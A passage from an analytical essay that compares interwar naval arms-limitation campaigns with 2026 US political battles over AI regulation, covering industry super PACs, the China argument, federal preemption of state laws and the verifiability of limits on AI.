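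The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. In late September he and the leaders of several companies, including Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, a critical commentary, notes that it had no explicit provisions for legal liability or enforcement. Leaders who disagreed about slowing down could therefore all sign it. The Kellogg–Briand Pact had similarly wide appeal in 1928.

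Opponents of restraint often argue that it would give China the lead in AI. The Next Web (2026) describes the industry's version, in which fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and give Chinese ones an edge. The argument is roughly that rules slow developers down and cost them money, and that Chinese developers, without the same burden, would catch up or overtake. On this view, the leader in AI would gain economic and military advantages that others might never recover. Restraint by one country would then weaken it without making the world safer, because developers elsewhere would build the dangerous systems anyway.

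People who favour restraint can dispute each step. Testing a model may cost little compared with building it, and an American lead might be large enough to survive some delay. China's government might also limit its own companies. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is narrower, because a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. Those who worry about China can reply that nobody can measure the lead precisely, and that a country which underestimated its rival might find out too late.

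The case against a limit depends heavily on whether it would bind one country or both. The British Navy League found it easier to argue against Britain disarming alone than against a treaty, and the argument about China is likewise strongest against AI rules that apply only to Americans. It is weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, if each could check that the other was complying.

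### Concentrated money and broad opinion

Olson's theory that small groups with large stakes can defeat large groups with small stakes fits Leading the Future better than it fits the navy leagues. Four donors could pay for nearly the whole network and had a direct interest in the industry. The Navy League of the United States had far less money and relied on members who won no contracts.

Public First fits the theory nearly as well, so the contest was not one between a rich industry and a public movement. Public First is also a network of a few large donors, and many of the donors it names work in AI. NDTV Profit's story describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Neither is a membership society, and no counterpart of the League of Nations Union took part in their contest over Bores. Public concern about AI may be broad, but the groups that spent money in its name did not depend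 on it.

The 2026 results suggest that the industry's money worked better where voters were paying less attention. The shipyards similarly had more success with individual contracts than with treaties. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, the money will matter most in committee, over details that few voters follow.

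The industry also has an advantage in Congress that American navalists lacked. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out, so 41 senators can usually stop one. That is many more than the nine who voted against the London Treaty, but Leading the Future's allies do not need the public to follow their reasons, because a bill can fail without anyone voting against restraint as such.

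The 60-vote rule hurts the AI industry too. Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state laws, and until Congress passes one, the state laws stand. Passing a bill can be hard even for an industry that spends heavily. Truthout reports that the cryptocurrency industry had spent over $200 million on the elections when the Clarity Act, a bill it wanted, failed to advance in the Senate in September by 49 votes to 50.

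### Government allies

The interwar navalists' most useful allies were admirals inside government. A close modern counterpart would be a military or intelligence agency that wanted more capable AI for its own work and encouraged a private group to campaign for it.

Public evidence from 2026 shows access to the president more clearly than it shows an arrangement of this kind. Zuckerberg visited the White House in October, and Meta gave $5 million towards Trump's $600 million ballroom. Trump's opposition to slowing AI is more useful to the industry than any admiral's opposition to disarmament was to the Navy League, because he can veto a law. But he may hold that view without encouragement from donors.

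Historians know of the Admiralty's 1930 request to the Navy League because the league's minutes survived. Federal filings list donors and payments, so they would not reveal a quiet understanding between an agency and a super PAC. Comparable records on AI may not become available for decades.

Unlike the interwar navy leagues, opponents of restraint on AI also have to fight rules that have already passed in several parts of their own country. New York, Colorado and California have passed AI laws, and Wiener and Rutinel took their experience of writing them to Congress.

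### Attacks on the other side's loyalty

The comparison is weakest on accusations of disloyalty. American patriotic societies linked disarmament campaigners to Moscow, but in the 2026 campaign people mainly accused their opponents of greed. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and critics of Anthropic suggested it supported rules that would help its own business. These attacks have more in common with the "merchants of death" campaign than with the spider web chart.

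The argument about China is about the consequences of restraint, and someone can make it while accepting that supporters of restraint are patriotic. It would become the interwar accusation if the speaker claimed that those supporters wanted China to win or were working for China.

A more likely parallel is misrepresentation of the other side's policy. The British Navy League misrepresented the League of Nations Union's policy, and advertisers could present a law on safety testing as a ban on AI, or claim that anyone who prefers national rules opposes all rules. The candidates were less divided. Lasher and Bores both supported AI safety, and some of Leading the Future's own beneficiaries wanted regulation.

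### Can one country end a limit for everyone?

Japan's notice of termination in 1934 ended the Washington Treaty for all five parties. No treaty limits the power of AI systems as the Washington Treaty limited battleships, so this cannot yet happen with AI. If governments did agree on limits, the interwar record suggests that the wording of the exit clause would matter a good deal. Under a clause like the Washington Treaty's, opponents who had lost in most countries could still end the limits for everyone by winning in the one most likely to leave.

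An American override of state laws would have a similar effect inside one country. For companies that lost in New York, Colorado and California, one win in Congress might replace all three states' rules. Public First Action, founded partly to oppose such an override, objects to federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (KERA News, 2026). The procedure differs, though. Japan needed nobody else's consent, while an override has to pass both houses and get the president's signature. Congress can also replace the state rules with stricter national ones, which Japan could not do for the other naval powers.

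The White House accord is easier to leave than the Washington Treaty was. Japan had to give two years' notice, but a company can abandon a voluntary accord at once, and its competitors may then feel they would lose too much by keeping their promises.

### Firms that ask for restraint

None of the shipbuilders that hired William Shearer is known to have paid for a peace society. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter AI rules, and its chief executive called for a slower pace. This is the largest difference between the interwar and AI cases.

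Support from inside the AI industry makes restraint more credible to politicians who cannot judge the technology themselves, as Admiral Pratt's support did for the London Treaty. Public disagreement among experts makes it harder for either side to claim expert consensus.

But a leading firm may also gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Naval limits similarly protected the countries that were already ahead, and Britain and the United States could accept a ratio of 5:5:3 more easily than Japanese officers could. A smaller AI company might object for the same reason to a standard that the largest firms helped to write. This doesn't settle whether a particular rule is good, because a rule can benefit its sponsor and also reduce danger.

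People within a company can also disagree. Altman said that the industry needed to slow down, and in October he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then OpenAI's president, Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. It would be a mistake to treat OpenAI as simply an opponent of restraint, or to assume that its employees agreed with Brockman.

### Warships could be counted

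Governments could check naval limits because battleships were very large and took years to build. They agreed on how to measure the ships' displacement and gun size, but experts still argued about what the numbers meant, for example over cruiser guns.

There is no agreed unit for measuring the capability of an AI model. Developers can improve a model without using more computers, and they can copy a finished one quickly. An inspector visiting two identical data centres could not tell from the buildings which had produced the more dangerous system.

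Some parts of AI development are easier to observe, since large data centres use a great deal of electricity and manufacturers know how many advanced chips they sell. A limit on chips or computing power would be the closest equivalent to a tonnage limit. It might also shift competition elsewhere, as the Washington Treaty shifted it from battleships to cruisers. Companies that could not buy more chips would have a stronger reason to get more out of the ones they had.

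### Why the comparison may mislead

The interwar evidence comes mainly from three countries over about fifteen years. The three cases were not independent, because they concerned the same treaties and each government watched the others. A pattern found in all three may reflect the circumstances of the 1920s and 1930s, especially the Depression and the occupation of Manchuria. A study of campaigns against limits on nuclear weapons or tobacco might reach different conclusions.

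The clearest big-navy victory was in Japan, and it depended on the naval staff's independence from the cabinet, an arrangement with no American equivalent. Elsewhere, navalists mostly lost treaty votes and got ships for reasons that had little to do with their campaigns.

Naval limits also saved governments money, which may have been the strongest practical argument for them, and the Treasury supported them in the 1920s. Supporters of AI restraint cannot count on similar help, because limits on AI would mostly restrict private investment. A finance minister would have less reason to support them and might worry about lost tax revenue.

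Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares a strategist. Fairshake collected a large fund, attacked candidates who favoured regulation and supported friendly ones in both parties. It spent $166 million on the 2026 elections. Fairshake's record is a better guide than any navy league's to where Leading the Future will spend its money next.
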